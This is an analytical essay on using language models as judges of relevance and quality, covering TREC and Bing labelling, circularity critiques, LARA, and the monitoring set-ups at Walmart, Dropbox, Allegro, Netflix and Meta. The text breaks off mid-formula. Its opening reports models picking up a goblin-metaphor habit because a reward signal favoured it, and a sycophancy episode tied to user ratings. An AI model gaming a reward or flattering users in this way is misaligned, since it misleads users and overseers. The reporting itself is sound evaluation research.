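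### Goblins, and the missing evidence about flattery

OpenAI later traced a different habit to a reward signal in much more detail. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so they were about 78 times as common in Nerdy responses as in others.

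The investigators compared answers that used the creature words with answers to the same training tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with the words higher. During training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with or without an instruction to be nerdy. OpenAI withdrew the personality, removed the reward signal and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so OpenAI had to add an instruction against goblins to its coding tool.

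Neither of OpenAI's posts on sycophancy reports a comparison like this. They don't give the weight of the thumbs signal, explain how OpenAI turned ratings into a reward, or include measurements of sycophancy before or after the update. Answers became more balanced after the rollback, which is good evidence that something in the update caused the problem, but the rollback reversed every change at once, so it doesn't show which one. Memory could have contributed too. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases, and when Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. To find out how much the thumbs signal mattered, OpenAI would have to train the same update without it and test both versions for sycophancy.

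## Judging search results: Bing and the TREC evaluations

Search companies paid people to rate results long before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and some now use language models for much of this work. Researchers have compared the models' ratings with ratings from trained assessors and from the people who made the searches.

### Relevance labels

A relevance label records how useful a document is for a particular search, usually on a scale of two to five grades. To evaluate a search engine, search teams add up the labels of the results it returns, often giving most weight to those at the top of the page. One standard measure, nDCG, divides this total by the total for the best possible ordering, so a perfect ranking scores 1. To train the engine, teams adjust its ranking model until documents with higher labels tend to come first.

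The best judge of a search result is the person who made the search, but few searchers stop to give careful feedback. Companies have therefore relied on trained assessors and, for large volumes, on crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. Google's guidelines for its raters run to more than 170 pages. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) reports that labellers can still miss that a searcher wants to reach a particular website. They then fail to give the engine credit for finding it, and collecting more labels from the same workers repeats the error.

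Labelling is also slow. Rokon, Desai and colleagues report in *AutoRelAnnotator* that three trained annotators at Walmart produce about 3,000 labels a day at $0.50 each.

Academic researchers share the cost of labelling through the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has organised for more than 30 years. Teams run their systems on the same queries, and NIST's assessors label a pool of the top results from all the systems. Other researchers can then reuse the labels to test new systems.

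### Bing's labeller

Microsoft has used language models, alongside expert labellers, for most of Bing's offline measurements since late 2022. It chooses the model and prompt that agree best with labels from real searchers. These searchers were employees, contractors and members of the public who rated results during or soon after their own searches. At the time of Thomas and colleagues' experiments, their labels provided about 2.5 million pairs of results, in about ten languages, in which the searcher preferred one result to the other.

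Microsoft used these preferences to compare GPT-4 with three groups of people.

| Labeller | Accuracy relative to typical crowd workers | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Typical crowd workers | – | 1 |
| Best crowd workers | +19% | 5 |
| Employees | +24% | 8 |
| GPT-4 | +28% | 1/20 |

GPT-4 predicted searchers' preferences better than Microsoft's own staff did. The staff were also guessing what a stranger wanted, which makes the result less surprising. The model had an advantage because Microsoft had chosen its prompt for agreement with labels of searchers' preferences. Thomas and colleagues published only relative figures, so readers can't tell how often any of the labellers were wrong.

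The researchers were more open about an experiment on 3,000 documents that TREC assessors had labelled for a 2004 evaluation. They built 32 prompts by switching five features on or off. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.20 to 0.64 between the model and the assessors. Asking the model to score topic and trustworthiness separately before giving an overall score raised kappa by 0.21 on average, while asking it to simulate five judges lowered kappa by 0.13. The researchers then paraphrased the best prompt 42 times without changing its meaning, and kappa still varied from 0.50 to 0.72, with no obvious reason why some wordings did better.

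To see whether the best of many prompts would keep its advantage, the researchers repeatedly split the documents in half, picked the best prompt on one half and tested it on the other. The chosen prompt beat the plainest one in all 1,000 trials, and the best paraphrase beat the original wording in 989. So choosing the best prompt was safe, although its score on the half used to choose it may still have been too high.

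Two groups of trained assessors had reached a kappa of 0.52 on another TREC collection, and Thomas and colleagues concluded that the model was already as good as people on this task. But the comparison is rough, because they had sampled equal numbers of documents from three grades, so two-thirds were relevant, compared with about 6% in the full collection. With the best prompt, the model identified about 79% of relevant documents and wrongly accepted about 10% of irrelevant ones. At the same error rates, its kappa on the full collection would be about 0.4, and about seven in ten of the documents it labelled relevant would be irrelevant.

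After deployment, Microsoft monitored the labeller in two ways. Every week, trained assessors relabelled a sample of its recent work, and specialists investigated any shift in how often or in what way they disagreed with it. The model also regularly relabelled a fixed set of queries, and any day-to-day change in those labels indicated a problem with the labelling system. Thomas and colleagues give no numerical threshold for either check. Large changes were rare, and the investigators agreed with the model as often as with the assessors. Microsoft also had to build harder sets of reference labels over time because good prompts began to score too similarly on the old ones.

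### Wrong labels, right order

Search teams often care more about which system is better than about individual labels, and a judge can get many labels wrong and still identify the better system. For example, a judge that misses 20% of relevant results and wrongly accepts 30% of irrelevant ones can still rank two systems correctly if those error rates are the same for both.

| System | Results people call relevant | Results the judge calls relevant |
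|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% |
| B | 50% | 55% |
| C | 40% | 50% |

The judge disagrees with people on about a quarter of the labels, and its kappa is only 0.5, but it ranks the systems correctly. Its errors have halved the gaps between their scores, so separating two similar systems would take more queries. If C's irrelevant results were of a kind the judge tends to overrate, and it wrongly accepted 60% of them, C's score would rise to 68% and C would rank first despite being the worst system. The ranking is reliable only if the judge makes similar errors on every system.

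Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It considers every possible pair of systems and counts how many pairs the two rankings put in the same order:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Identical rankings score 1 and reversed rankings −1. In the last example, the judge ranks the systems C, A, B and people rank them A, B, C. They agree only on the order of A and B, so tau is (1 − 2) / 3, or −0.33. A tau of 0.89 means the rankings disagree on about 5.5% of pairs.

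Thomas and colleagues ranked 110 systems on the 2004 TREC data, once using GPT-4's labels and once using human labels. The tau between the two rankings was 0.77 to 0.86, depending on how the team scored the systems. In an earlier study on different data, rankings based on labels from different human assessors had a tau of 0.94.

### UMBRELA at TREC

Other researchers couldn't rerun Microsoft's experiment because it used a private version of GPT-4. *UMBRELA* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) introduced an open-source tool that does the same job and is now the standard LLM judge in much of this research.

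In 2024, organisers of a workshop on LLM evaluation held the LLMJudge challenge to compare different judges on the same material. Eight teams submitted 42 sets of labels for TREC results from 2023. According to the *Report on the 1st Workshop on Large Language Model for Evaluation* (2024), teams also had to submit their exact prompts, and the organisers measured kappa for the individual labels and tau for the resulting order of systems. Language models had written 10 of the 25 test queries (*Judging the Judges*, 2025), so the challenge only partly tested the judging of real people's searches.

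A larger test came with TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds documents and a language model uses them to write an answer. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) covers only the retrieval stage, with 77 entries from 19 teams. The queries were recent Bing searches, so GPT-4o, the model inside UMBRELA, was unlikely to have seen labels for them. NIST used four procedures to judge relevance.

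| Procedure | Queries | What the assessors did |
|---|---|---|
| Fully manual | 27 | Labelled every passage in the pool |
| Filtering | 29 | Labelled only the passages UMBRELA had not marked irrelevant, without seeing its labels |
| Post-editing | 30 | Saw UMBRELA's labels for the remaining passages and corrected them |
| Fully automatic | 301 | Nothing |

UMBRELA was more lenient than the assessors. Of about 330 passages per query in the fully manual group, UMBRELA rated 225 as at least related to the query, while the assessors rated 157 that highly. But the two sets of labels ranked the systems similarly, with a tau of 0.89. Involving people didn't seem to bring the ranking closer to the fully manual one. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA could replace manual labels for comparing systems, and that paying people to check its work had no obvious benefit. The second conclusion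 is weaker because each procedure that involved people covered different queries, so the study couldn't compare manual and assisted labels on the same passages.

A lenient judge's ability to rank systems in the right order can depend on the measure. *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of search in Brazilian Portuguese, also found that LLM labels were too generous. They were good enough to compare systems using nDCG, which gives most credit for putting relevant documents near the top, but not using the plain share of relevant documents in the top ten, probably because relevant documents were scarce and false positives made up more of the count. Thomas and colleagues found nearly the opposite in their TREC experiment, where the best systems were most consistent when measured by the plain share. A team would therefore have to check its own measure on its own data.

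The TREC organisers kept using human labels the next year. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes longer queries, which GPT-4.1 broke into parts and people reviewed. NIST's assessors then graded each passage by how many parts it addressed. In a new task, teams could submit their own relevance labels.

### The circularity argument

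Ian Soboroff of NIST opposes fully automatic labelling in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024), although he was one of the researchers on the UMBRELA study. He argues that "retrieval and evaluation are the same problem", since both require predicting which documents are relevant. An LLM judge is then just another search system, and treating its labels as the truth makes it the best system possible by definition. A system that found a relevant document the judge missed would get no credit for it.

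Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, reanalysed the 2024 TREC results. They point out that a few very poor systems are easy for any judge to rank, which raises the overall tau. Among the top 20 systems, tau fell from 0.89 to 0.51, which means the judge and the assessors ranked about a quarter of the pairs of systems in opposite order. Researchers need the judge to be accurate in this range to show that a new method beats the best existing ones. Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that some of the disagreement is noise, because the top systems were close together and people had labelled only 27 queries. A second panel of assessors might also have disagreed with the first about the top 20, but nobody tested this.

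Their other evidence comes from systems that contain a judge. Clarke's team had deliberately entered one in the TREC evaluation. It pooled the top 20 documents from each of 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o grade them, and put the highest-graded ones first. It ranked 5th on UMBRELA's labels but 28th on the assessors'. Another of the team's entries used an LLM judge to reorder the track's standard results and rose from 9th to 4th on the assessors' labels. A judge can evidently be a useful part of a search engine, so honest developers have a reason to include one.

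Clarke and Dietz then simulated every system doing this. They reordered each system's results by UMBRELA's labels and scored them with both UMBRELA's labels and the human assessors'. Scores on the assessors' labels improved, but tau among the top 60 systems fell from about 0.84 to 0.63, and among the top five it was −0.40. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 on UMBRELA's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 on the assessors'.

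The simulation exaggerates the problem somewhat. It used the same labels for ranking and scoring, whereas a real developer's judge would produce slightly different ones. It also made the systems more alike, and any two sets of labels will disagree more about the order of similar systems. But neither objection accounts for the inflated scores, and a team that saw 0.95 would think it had almost solved the task.

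Defenders of LLM labels rely mainly on measurements. Upadhyay and colleagues tested UMBRELA on new queries and a varied set of systems, and found that it ranked the systems much as people did. But few of those systems contained an LLM judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen if most did. Thomas and colleagues accept that developers could overfit to a judge, but say their data show no sign of it yet, which they attribute to the model being closer to searchers' preferences than human labellers are. They also suggest thinking of the judge as a teacher. A large model may be too slow to rank results while a user waits, so a company trains a small, fast model to imitate it. The small model improves as it gets closer to the judge, as long as the judge is still better.

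When Microsoft retrained parts of Bing's ranking model on the judge's labels, relevance improved in one step by about as much as it normally would in six months. Thomas and colleagues don't say whether people or the judge measured that gain. If it was the judge, some of the gain could be circular.

A re-ranker is the part of a search system that reorders an initial list of results. In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) turned eight re-rankers into judges by converting their scores into "relevant" or "not relevant". Each judge then compared nine systems: a standard keyword search alone and the same search followed by each of the re-rankers. The judges rated the system with their own re-ranker highest, followed by those with re-rankers from the same family.

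The judges' preference for their own re-ranker is almost guaranteed, because the re-ranker sorted the documents by the same scores that the judge used to label them. The family preference is more informative, because it suggests that a developer can benefit from a judge's errors without using that judge, by building on a related model. This is similar to the self-preference found among reward models. The judges also had biases between families.

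The same experiments weaken the teacher defence. On five years of TREC data, the re-rankers agreed with human assessors at least as well as UMBRELA in about 40% of comparisons, and ranked systems at least as well in about half. If re-rankers, which are ordinary components of search engines, can already match the judge, the judge may not stay ahead of the systems it is supposed to teach.

I think the critics are right about TREC, but the defenders have the better case at Bing. Microsoft can use labels from Bing searchers to check whether its judge still predicts what people want, and replace the judge if it doesn't. Researchers may reuse a TREC collection for years without anyone updating its labels, while developers build systems that increasingly resemble the judge that produced those labels.

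### Asking people about the doubtful cases

A compromise is to have people label the documents where their help matters most and let a model label the rest. Takehi and Sakai, with Soboroff and Ellen Voorhees of NIST, developed a method for this called LARA (*LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments*, 2024). The model first estimates the probability that each document is relevant. If the model is biased, a document it rates at 50% may not really have an even chance of being relevant, so sending people the documents rated near 50% may miss the most uncertain ones.

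LARA therefore uses people's labels to correct the model's probabilities as the work proceeds. Suppose people find that only half of the documents the model rates 70% likely to be relevant are in fact relevant, and only a fifth of those it rates at 50%. LARA then sends people more of the documents rated at 70%, because those are the most uncertain, and can mark the ones rated at 50% irrelevant without asking. After each new label, LARA updates this correction and chooses the next document. When the labelling budget runs out, it uses the corrected probabilities to label the remaining documents.

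The researchers tested LARA on four TREC collections that already had human labels. The table shows tau against the full set of human labels for one of them, TREC-8. That collection has 131 systems and 86,829 labels. The model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.788 with no human help.

| Human labels | People only, top results first | Model plus human labels on random documents | LARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 170 | 0.547 | 0.788 | 0.845 |
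| About 1,360 | 0.699 | 0.789 | 0.882 |
| About 5,430 | 0.882 | 0.797 | 0.904 |
| About 21,700 | 0.940 | 0.832 | 0.950 |
| About 43,400 | 0.982 | 0.898 | 0.977 |

LARA improved the ranking more with 170 human labels than labelling random documents did with 5,430. Once people had labelled half the collection, they no longer needed the model. The model alone misplaced one system by 99 places, and LARA reduced the largest error to 20 places with 5,430 human labels.

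The method helped much less where the model was already good. On two other collections, the model alone reached about 0.95, and labelling one document in 64 added less than 0.01. A better prompt can also produce much of the gain. On TREC-8, a different prompt raised the model's unaided score from 0.788 to 0.871, nearly as much as LARA gained from 1,360 human labels. But the same prompt lowered the score on TREC-7 from 0.861 to 0.846, and without human labels nobody would know which prompt to use.

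LARA doesn't solve the circularity problem. It applies the same correction to all documents with the same estimated probability, whichever system found them. If a search engine built on a similar model returns bad documents that the judge confidently labels relevant, LARA is unlikely to send them to a person. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) proposes training a small judge for each query on one assessor's labels, deliberately overfitting it to that person's idea of relevance. These judges agreed with people significantly more than prompted LLMs did on documents further down the list of results, though not always on the top ten. They start from existing ranking models, so they could still share some errors with the systems they judge.

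### Labels and thresholds at companies today

Walmart trains its judges instead of only prompting them. In Rokon and colleagues' tests on rating products for a search, the company's annotators agreed with each other 89% of the time, while GPT-4 and Claude 3, both now old models, were correct about 70% of the time. Three smaller models trained on 1.2 million labelled pairs reached 87% to 89%. Walmart runs the cheapest first and passes an item to the next only if the confidence score is too low. These scores become less reliable over time, so Walmart recalibrates them every quarter on a rolling sample of 50,000 items, whether or not accuracy has fallen. Relabelling the whole sample at $0.50 per item would cost $25,000.

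Dropbox uses an LLM judge to produce training labels for the search model behind Dash, its workplace assistant. According to InfoQ's *Scaling Human Judgment*, people label a small set of documents, which Dropbox uses to calibrate the judge. The judge then labels hundreds of thousands or even millions more, about 100 for every human label. At that ratio, people would have supplied at least a few thousand labels, although InfoQ gives no exact number and no required level of agreement. Dropbox checks the judge on human-labelled examples kept out of the training set. It also looks for documents that users clicked despite a low rating from the judge, or skipped despite a high one. Some errors come from missing context, so the judge can run extra searches to learn, for example, that "diet sprite" is the name of a performance tool inside Dropbox.

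The online marketplace Allegro collected more than 380,000 human labels in Polish, Czech, Slovak and Hungarian with the help of about 30 experts, according to its paper *Automating Search Relevance Assessment at Scale with LLM-as-a-Judge*. Two annotators labelled each product separately, and an expert settled any disagreement. Allegro based the judge's prompt on the annotators' instructions.

Allegro sets no fixed pass mark. When it wanted to replace Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with a cheaper model run on its own computers, it required the new model to agree with the human labels as closely as Gemini did. It measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalises large errors more than small ones.

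| Language | Best local model | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Polish | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Czech | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Slovak | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Hungarian | 0.67 | 0.73 |

The local model passed only in Polish, and Allegro still recommends Gemini for the other three languages. The local model beat Gemini in Polish when it labelled one product at a time and Gemini labelled a whole page of results at once. When Gemini also labelled one product at a time, both scored 0.69. Allegro says the local model cuts inference costs by about 60%.

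Allegro rejected several other models. One, PLLuM, gave the right label 84% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.17 because it got there by favoring the class that most products belonged to. Another agreed with people slightly better than the model Allegro chose, but about 5% of its output was unreadable.

A relative standard like this can't reveal a weakness in the baseline. On one test set, Gemini correctly identified 93% of the products that were exactly what the shopper wanted, but only 48% of the irrelevant ones. It may have put some of the irrelevant products it missed in other low categories, such as poor substitutes. But a replacement could still match Gemini's overall score and be bad at recognising the results that Allegro most needs to fix.

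## A threshold set by human disagreement: Netflix

Netflix compares its judges with human raters, whom it measures again every week, rather than with an earlier judge as Allegro did. A judge has to score nearly as well as the average rater, and how far below that average it can fall depends on how far apart the raters' own scores are.

### Checking the explanations

Kong, Olds and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, describe a system that tells Netflix members why it has recommended a title. It might say that a holiday romance is like *My Secret Santa*, which the member has watched. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of these explanations a week. It writes each explanation for a title rather than for an individual member, and a separate model picks the one each member sees, so a single bad explanation can reach many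 people.

Explanations have to be accurate, specific to the title and inoffensive, but Netflix keeps its exact criteria confidential. The paper gives results for three criteria, each with its own LLM judge that returns a pass or fail with a reason. An explanation must pass every required criterion before members see it. If it fails, the writing model receives the judge's reason and tries again, up to three times. Over 75% of explanations eventually pass. Requiring a pass on every criterion makes the check stricter than any single judge. If three judges each wrongly rejected 5% of good explanations, independently of one another, together they would reject about 14% of them.

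Before launch, Netflix had about 900 explanations with human labels. Its writing experts wrote some to show particular faults, a language model generated borderline ones, and the rest came from an early version of the system. About 54% were failures, a far higher share than in production, which has too few failures for tuning a judge. A judge's score on this set therefore doesn't show how many bad explanations reach members. During the tests, raters labelled about 300 more explanations a week, and Netflix added these to the tuning data.

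### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

All the judges use the same short prompt with a slot for the rubric, and re-tuning changes only the rubric. The first rubric comes from the guidelines that Netflix's writing experts prepared for the human raters.

In each round, the judge labels the examples and gives its reasons. When the judge and a person both fail an explanation, a second language model, the meta-judge, checks whether they gave the same reason. A third model then rewrites the rubric using every example the judge mislabeled and every one it correctly rejected for the wrong reason. The rounds continue until the judge meets a set standard on each metric or reaches a maximum number of attempts. Netflix keeps the rubric that scored best on separate validation examples. Kong and colleagues call this method reasoning-aligned rubric tuning.

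The judge's reasons matter because the writing model uses them as instructions. Suppose a clumsy sentence in an explanation calls a bleak thriller heartwarming. The human rater fails the explanation for the false description, and the judge fails it for the clumsy wording. Their labels agree, but the writing model would probably return a smoother sentence with the same false description.

Three metrics decide which rubric is best. Netflix treats a pass as the positive result, so its "specificity" is the share of bad explanations that the judge rejects, which is called sensitivity when a failure is the positive result. Recall is the share of good explanations that the judge passes. Reasoning agreement is the share of all bad explanations that the judge rejects for the same reason as the person. The combined score is

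score = 3 × specificity + recall + reasoning agreement

Specificity has three times the weight because a bad explanation that passes reaches members, while a good one that fails is only sent back for revision or, at worst, dropped. The preference for caution is stronger than three to one. Catching a bad explanation for the right reason raises two of the three terms, which gives it an effective weight of four. The weights also apply to rates, and most explanations in production are good. If one in ten were bad, a point of specificity would represent one bad explanation in every thousand, and the three points of recall that offset it would represent 27 good ones. Rejecting up to 27 good explanations to stop one bad one would therefore not lower the score, even without the credit for right reasons. That trade-off could still be sensible, since a rejection usually leads only to a rewrite.

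To test whether the reasons helped, Kong and colleagues ran the same procedure with and without them on eight random splits of the data. On the first criterion, using reasons raised specificity more but lowered recall. On the second, the original rubric already scored close to the maximum, and the two versions did equally well. On the third, tuning on wrong labels alone made specificity fall sharply in every round, so the procedure kept essentially the original rubric. Tuning with reasons improved both specificity and reasoning agreement. The researchers did not compare their method with other automatic ways of improving a prompt.

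The method depends on the meta-judge, another language model, which agreed with trained raters on 98.6% of 300 pairs of reasons. As the paper acknowledges, deciding whether two reasons match is easier than judging an explanation, and the meta-judge and the main judge may share some errors because they use the same family of models.

### How the threshold moves

For the weekly check, Netflix samples about 300 explanations, including some that passed at once, some that passed after revision and some that the system dropped. Including dropped explanations lets the raters find any that the judge wrongly rejected. The sample favours newer titles, where Netflix expects drift to appear first.

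At least three people rate each explanation, and their majority verdict becomes the reference label. Netflix then scores the judge and each rater against those labels. On every metric, it requires

judge's score ≥ raters' mean − 2 × raters' standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the raters' scores are spread around their mean. Suppose three raters have specificity scores of 0.92, 0.88 and 0.84. Their mean is 0.88, and the scores differ from it by 0.04, 0 and −0.04, so the standard deviation is √((0.04² + 0² + 0.04²) / 2), or 0.04. The threshold is 0.88 − 2 × 0.04, or 0.80.

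| Raters' scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92, 0.88, 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| 0.96, 0.88, 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.55 |

A judge that scored 0.78 would trigger an alert in the first case and pass in the other two. Netflix applies the rule to the whole sample and separately to newly added titles. The paper doesn't explain how the rule works for reasoning agreement, given that a majority vote produces a label but no reasoning to compare with the judge's.

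### Hard explanations or careless raters?

Kong and colleagues chose a moving threshold so that a judge would not be penalised for explanations that people also find hard to rate. Other research supports the idea that people and models struggle with the same items. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares language models with one human rater at a time, after sorting texts by whether two other raters agreed. Agreement between the models and the rater was much lower on texts where the other two disagreed. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people rated each conversation turn and were unanimous on only about a quarter of the turns. An LLM judge matched the most common human rating more often when more of the five had chosen it.

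But Netflix's standard deviation measures how much the raters' scores differ, not how hard the explanations are. If a difficult week lowered all three raters to 0.80, the standard deviation would be zero and the judge's threshold would still be 0.80, as in the first row of the table, even though the raters' average had dropped by 8 points.

One careless rater has the opposite effect. In the last row of the table, two raters do well and the third does badly, perhaps after misreading a guideline. The threshold falls to 0.55, although the explanations may be no harder to judge than usual. A judge that flipped a coin would catch half of the bad explanations, so it would nearly pass on specificity.

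Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) show in *Beyond correlation* how noisy human labels can make a judge look better than it is. They asked Claude 3 Sonnet whether one sentence followed from another, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle several raters. Over one full dataset, people agreed with each other at 0.72 and the model agreed with their majority at 0.74, which suggests it was as good as a person. On the 60% of items where people were unanimous, the model scored only 0.85. The human score there was 1.00 only because the researchers had selected items on which those people agreed, and a new person would probably also have scored below 1.00. Still, the overall figure hid that the model often disagreed with people on clear cases.

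They propose reporting the judge's agreement with human raters separately for clear and disputed items. Netflix already collects at least three labels for each explanation, so it could do this without collecting more. If it also set a minimum score for the explanations on which all raters agreed, a judge that got easy cases wrong would fail even if a careless rater had lowered the overall threshold.

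### Three raters and their own majority

A standard deviation calculated from three numbers is very unstable. Suppose each week's three raters came from a large pool whose scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.04. The standard deviation of their three scores would be below 0.02 in 22% of weeks and above 0.06 in 11%. If the mean were 0.88, the threshold would be above 0.84 in the first case and below 0.76 in the second, even if the judge, the explanations and the pool of raters stayed the same.

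The check on newly added titles is even more fragile. If it included only 12 bad explanations, and the raters caught 12, 11 and 10 of them, the threshold would be 0.75. The judge could then miss a quarter of the bad explanations and still pass, even though new titles are where Netflix most expects trouble.

Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, used a similar rule at NVIDIA to classify 54 LLM judges. Three experts rated 1,994 answers, and the unit was the standard deviation of the kappas for the three pairs of experts. Judges that correlated strongly with people met the final standard if their kappa was no more than one standard deviation below the human average, and 27 did. Eighteen met a limit of half a standard deviation, and 33 met a limit of 1.96. An error in the standard deviation has the same effect as changing the limit, so if the three experts' ratings had happened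 to give a standard deviation half or twice as large, the number of acceptable judges could have changed by about as much.

Netflix's rule is also biased against the judge, because each rater helps decide the majority label and the judge has no vote. If three raters flipped coins, each would match the majority label 75% of the time on average, because all three would agree on a quarter of the explanations and two of the three would agree on the rest. Any judge, however good, would match those labels only half the time on average.

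The bias is smaller with competent raters, but it doesn't disappear. Suppose good and bad explanations are equally common, and each rater is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. Each rater will match the majority 91% of the time, but an equally accurate judge will match it only 88% of the time. If the raters and the judge are all right 80% of the time, the figures are 84% and 74%. A judge that is as good as the raters could therefore trigger an alert. Noisy raters can make the threshold too easy to meet if one is much worse than the others, or too hard if they are all equally poor.

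Kong and colleagues discuss only the wider margin and present it as an advantage. They say, without describing how, that Netflix trains and calibrates its raters, which should limit careless labelling. They don't list as limitations that a standard deviation based on three raters is unstable, or that the raters help decide the majority.

Other tests avoid that last problem. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) leaves out one rater at a time and compares how well the judge and that rater each agree with the remaining raters. The judge passes if it does at least about as well as the omitted rater in half or more of these comparisons, with a small allowance for its lower cost. If all the raters flipped coins, the judge and the omitted rater would each agree with any other rater half the time, so neither would have an advantage. The test needs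 at least three raters and 50 to 100 examples.

In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) developed a version for projects in which different people label different items. It takes three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and measures how much agreement among the three changes. Agreement may fall by at most 10% of the human disagreement. For example, if human agreement is 0.60, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, disagreement is 0.40 and agreement may fall by up to 0.04. The test repeats this on many random resamples of the items, and the judge passes only if the drop in agreement stays within the limit in at least 95% of them.

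This margin, like Netflix's, widens as people disagree more. In the researchers' simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass the test once human agreement fell below 0.1, so they advise against using the test when agreement is below 0.2. Netflix's published rule sets no minimum level of agreement.

The two rules also treat small samples differently. A small sample makes the AltRA test harder to pass, because the test requires evidence that the judge is good enough. At Netflix, a small sample tends to spread the raters' scores and lower the threshold. The AltRA approach suits decisions about whether to adopt a judge, while an alarm for a judge already in use can reasonably require some evidence of a problem. But an alarm that becomes less sensitive as the sample shrinks can miss a real decline.

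### After an alert

A score below the threshold on any metric triggers an alert, and Netflix then re-tunes the judge on its enlarged set of labelled explanations. People must review and approve the new rubric before it goes into use, and Netflix keeps the previous rubric so that it can switch back.

This protects against a new rubric that is worse than the old one. It gives less protection when the explanations have changed, because the rubric Netflix would return to is the one that caused the alert. The paper doesn't say what the reviewers check or how much better the new rubric has to be. To save effort, they could read only the explanations on which the two rubrics give different verdicts.

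The automatic response to drift has not yet been triggered in production. Netflix monitored the judge during a five-week A/B test with tens of millions of members, and the judge's scores stayed above the threshold on every metric, including for newly added titles. Kong and colleagues say they have therefore validated the response only offline. They also say their experiments, which lasted months, were too short to show how the system would cope with changes over years.

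With three metrics, two groups of titles and five weeks, Netflix must have made at least 30 comparisons without an alert. A judge close to the threshold would probably have fallen below it at least once by chance, so either the judge was good or the thresholds were low. The paper doesn't give the weekly scores needed to tell which. The rule could miss a slow decline, since it compares the judge with that week's raters and never with the judge's earlier results. The judge's score could fall from 0.95 to 0.82 without an alert if the threshold stayed at 0.80.

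The A/B test provides little evidence about the judge because it compared members who saw explanations with members who saw none. Those who saw explanations watched 0.2% more from titles new to them and had 0.3% more sessions in which they found something to play. Members did not complain about the quality of the explanations. To measure what the judge contributed, Netflix would have needed a third group that received explanations without the judge's checks.

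### Faults that the scores missed

The weekly reading turned up problems even though the judge passed every check. In some borderline cases, the verdict depended on how confidently the explanation was worded rather than how good the recommendation was. Other problems were concentrated in particular genres. For example, two stand-up comedy specials could share the same descriptive tags but come from very different cultural settings, which made them a poor comparison. Other explanations met every required criterion but still read as confusing or odd.

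Agreement scores can easily miss faults like these because the raters and the judge follow the same guidelines. If the guidelines don't mention odd phrasing, a rater and a judge can both correctly pass an oddly phrased sentence, which raises their agreement.

When the same kind of problem keeps appearing, Netflix's writing experts revise the guidelines and re-tune the affected judges, so the raters and the judges move to the new standard together. But the existing labels still follow the old guidelines, and the paper doesn't report whether anyone relabels the explanations rated earlier before Netflix uses them to tune the judges again.

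## A judge found to be no better than chance: Meta's business agents

Meta audited a panel of LLM judges that had been grading its business agents for more than a year, and found that the panel did no better than chance at deciding whether an agent was at fault. Netflix's judges, by contrast, stayed above their threshold in every weekly check. Luo and Gao (2026), who work at Meta, describe the audit and the company's response in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*.

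### Two kinds of failure

The agents answer customers' messages on behalf of many businesses. Luo and Gao don't name the product, but Meta sells a service of this kind, Meta Business Agent. Davison (2026), in *Meta Business Agent is AI for businesses of all sizes*, reported that more than a million businesses were using it on WhatsApp and Messenger.

Each agent works from one business's catalogue, price list, FAQs and written procedures. "We deliver there in three days" may be true for one shop and false for another, so a judge needs the shop's own information to check it. Meta grades whole conversations rather than single replies because some faults only show up across several messages, such as when an agent asks for the same order number twice or contradicts an earlier promise.

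When a conversation fails, Meta also needs to know why. Meta can fix an agent that had the information and still got the answer wrong, but if the shop never supplied its delivery times, for example, Meta can only ask for them. Both problems can occur in the same conversation. Luo and Gao call them "model-capability gaps" and "knowledge-coverage gaps". I'll call them agent failures and missing information.

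Each judge on the panel answers one yes-or-no question, such as whether the agent made something up or followed the shop's procedure, and gives its reasons. Software combines the answers by fixed rules. It generally counts the conversation as an agent failure if any judge that looks for agent faults finds one. Human reviewers label samples of the same conversations.

### Net detection rate

Luo and Gao measure the panel by its net detection rate, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. For agent failures, that is the share of failures the panel catches minus the share of other conversations it wrongly flags. A perfect panel scores 1, and a panel that flags good and bad conversations equally often scores 0, which is no better than chance.

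Suppose a panel flags 70% of failures and 15% of other conversations, so its net detection rate is 0.55. If 20% of conversations really fail, the panel reports

0.70 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.26

or 26%. The general formula is

observed rate = false-positive rate + net detection rate × true rate

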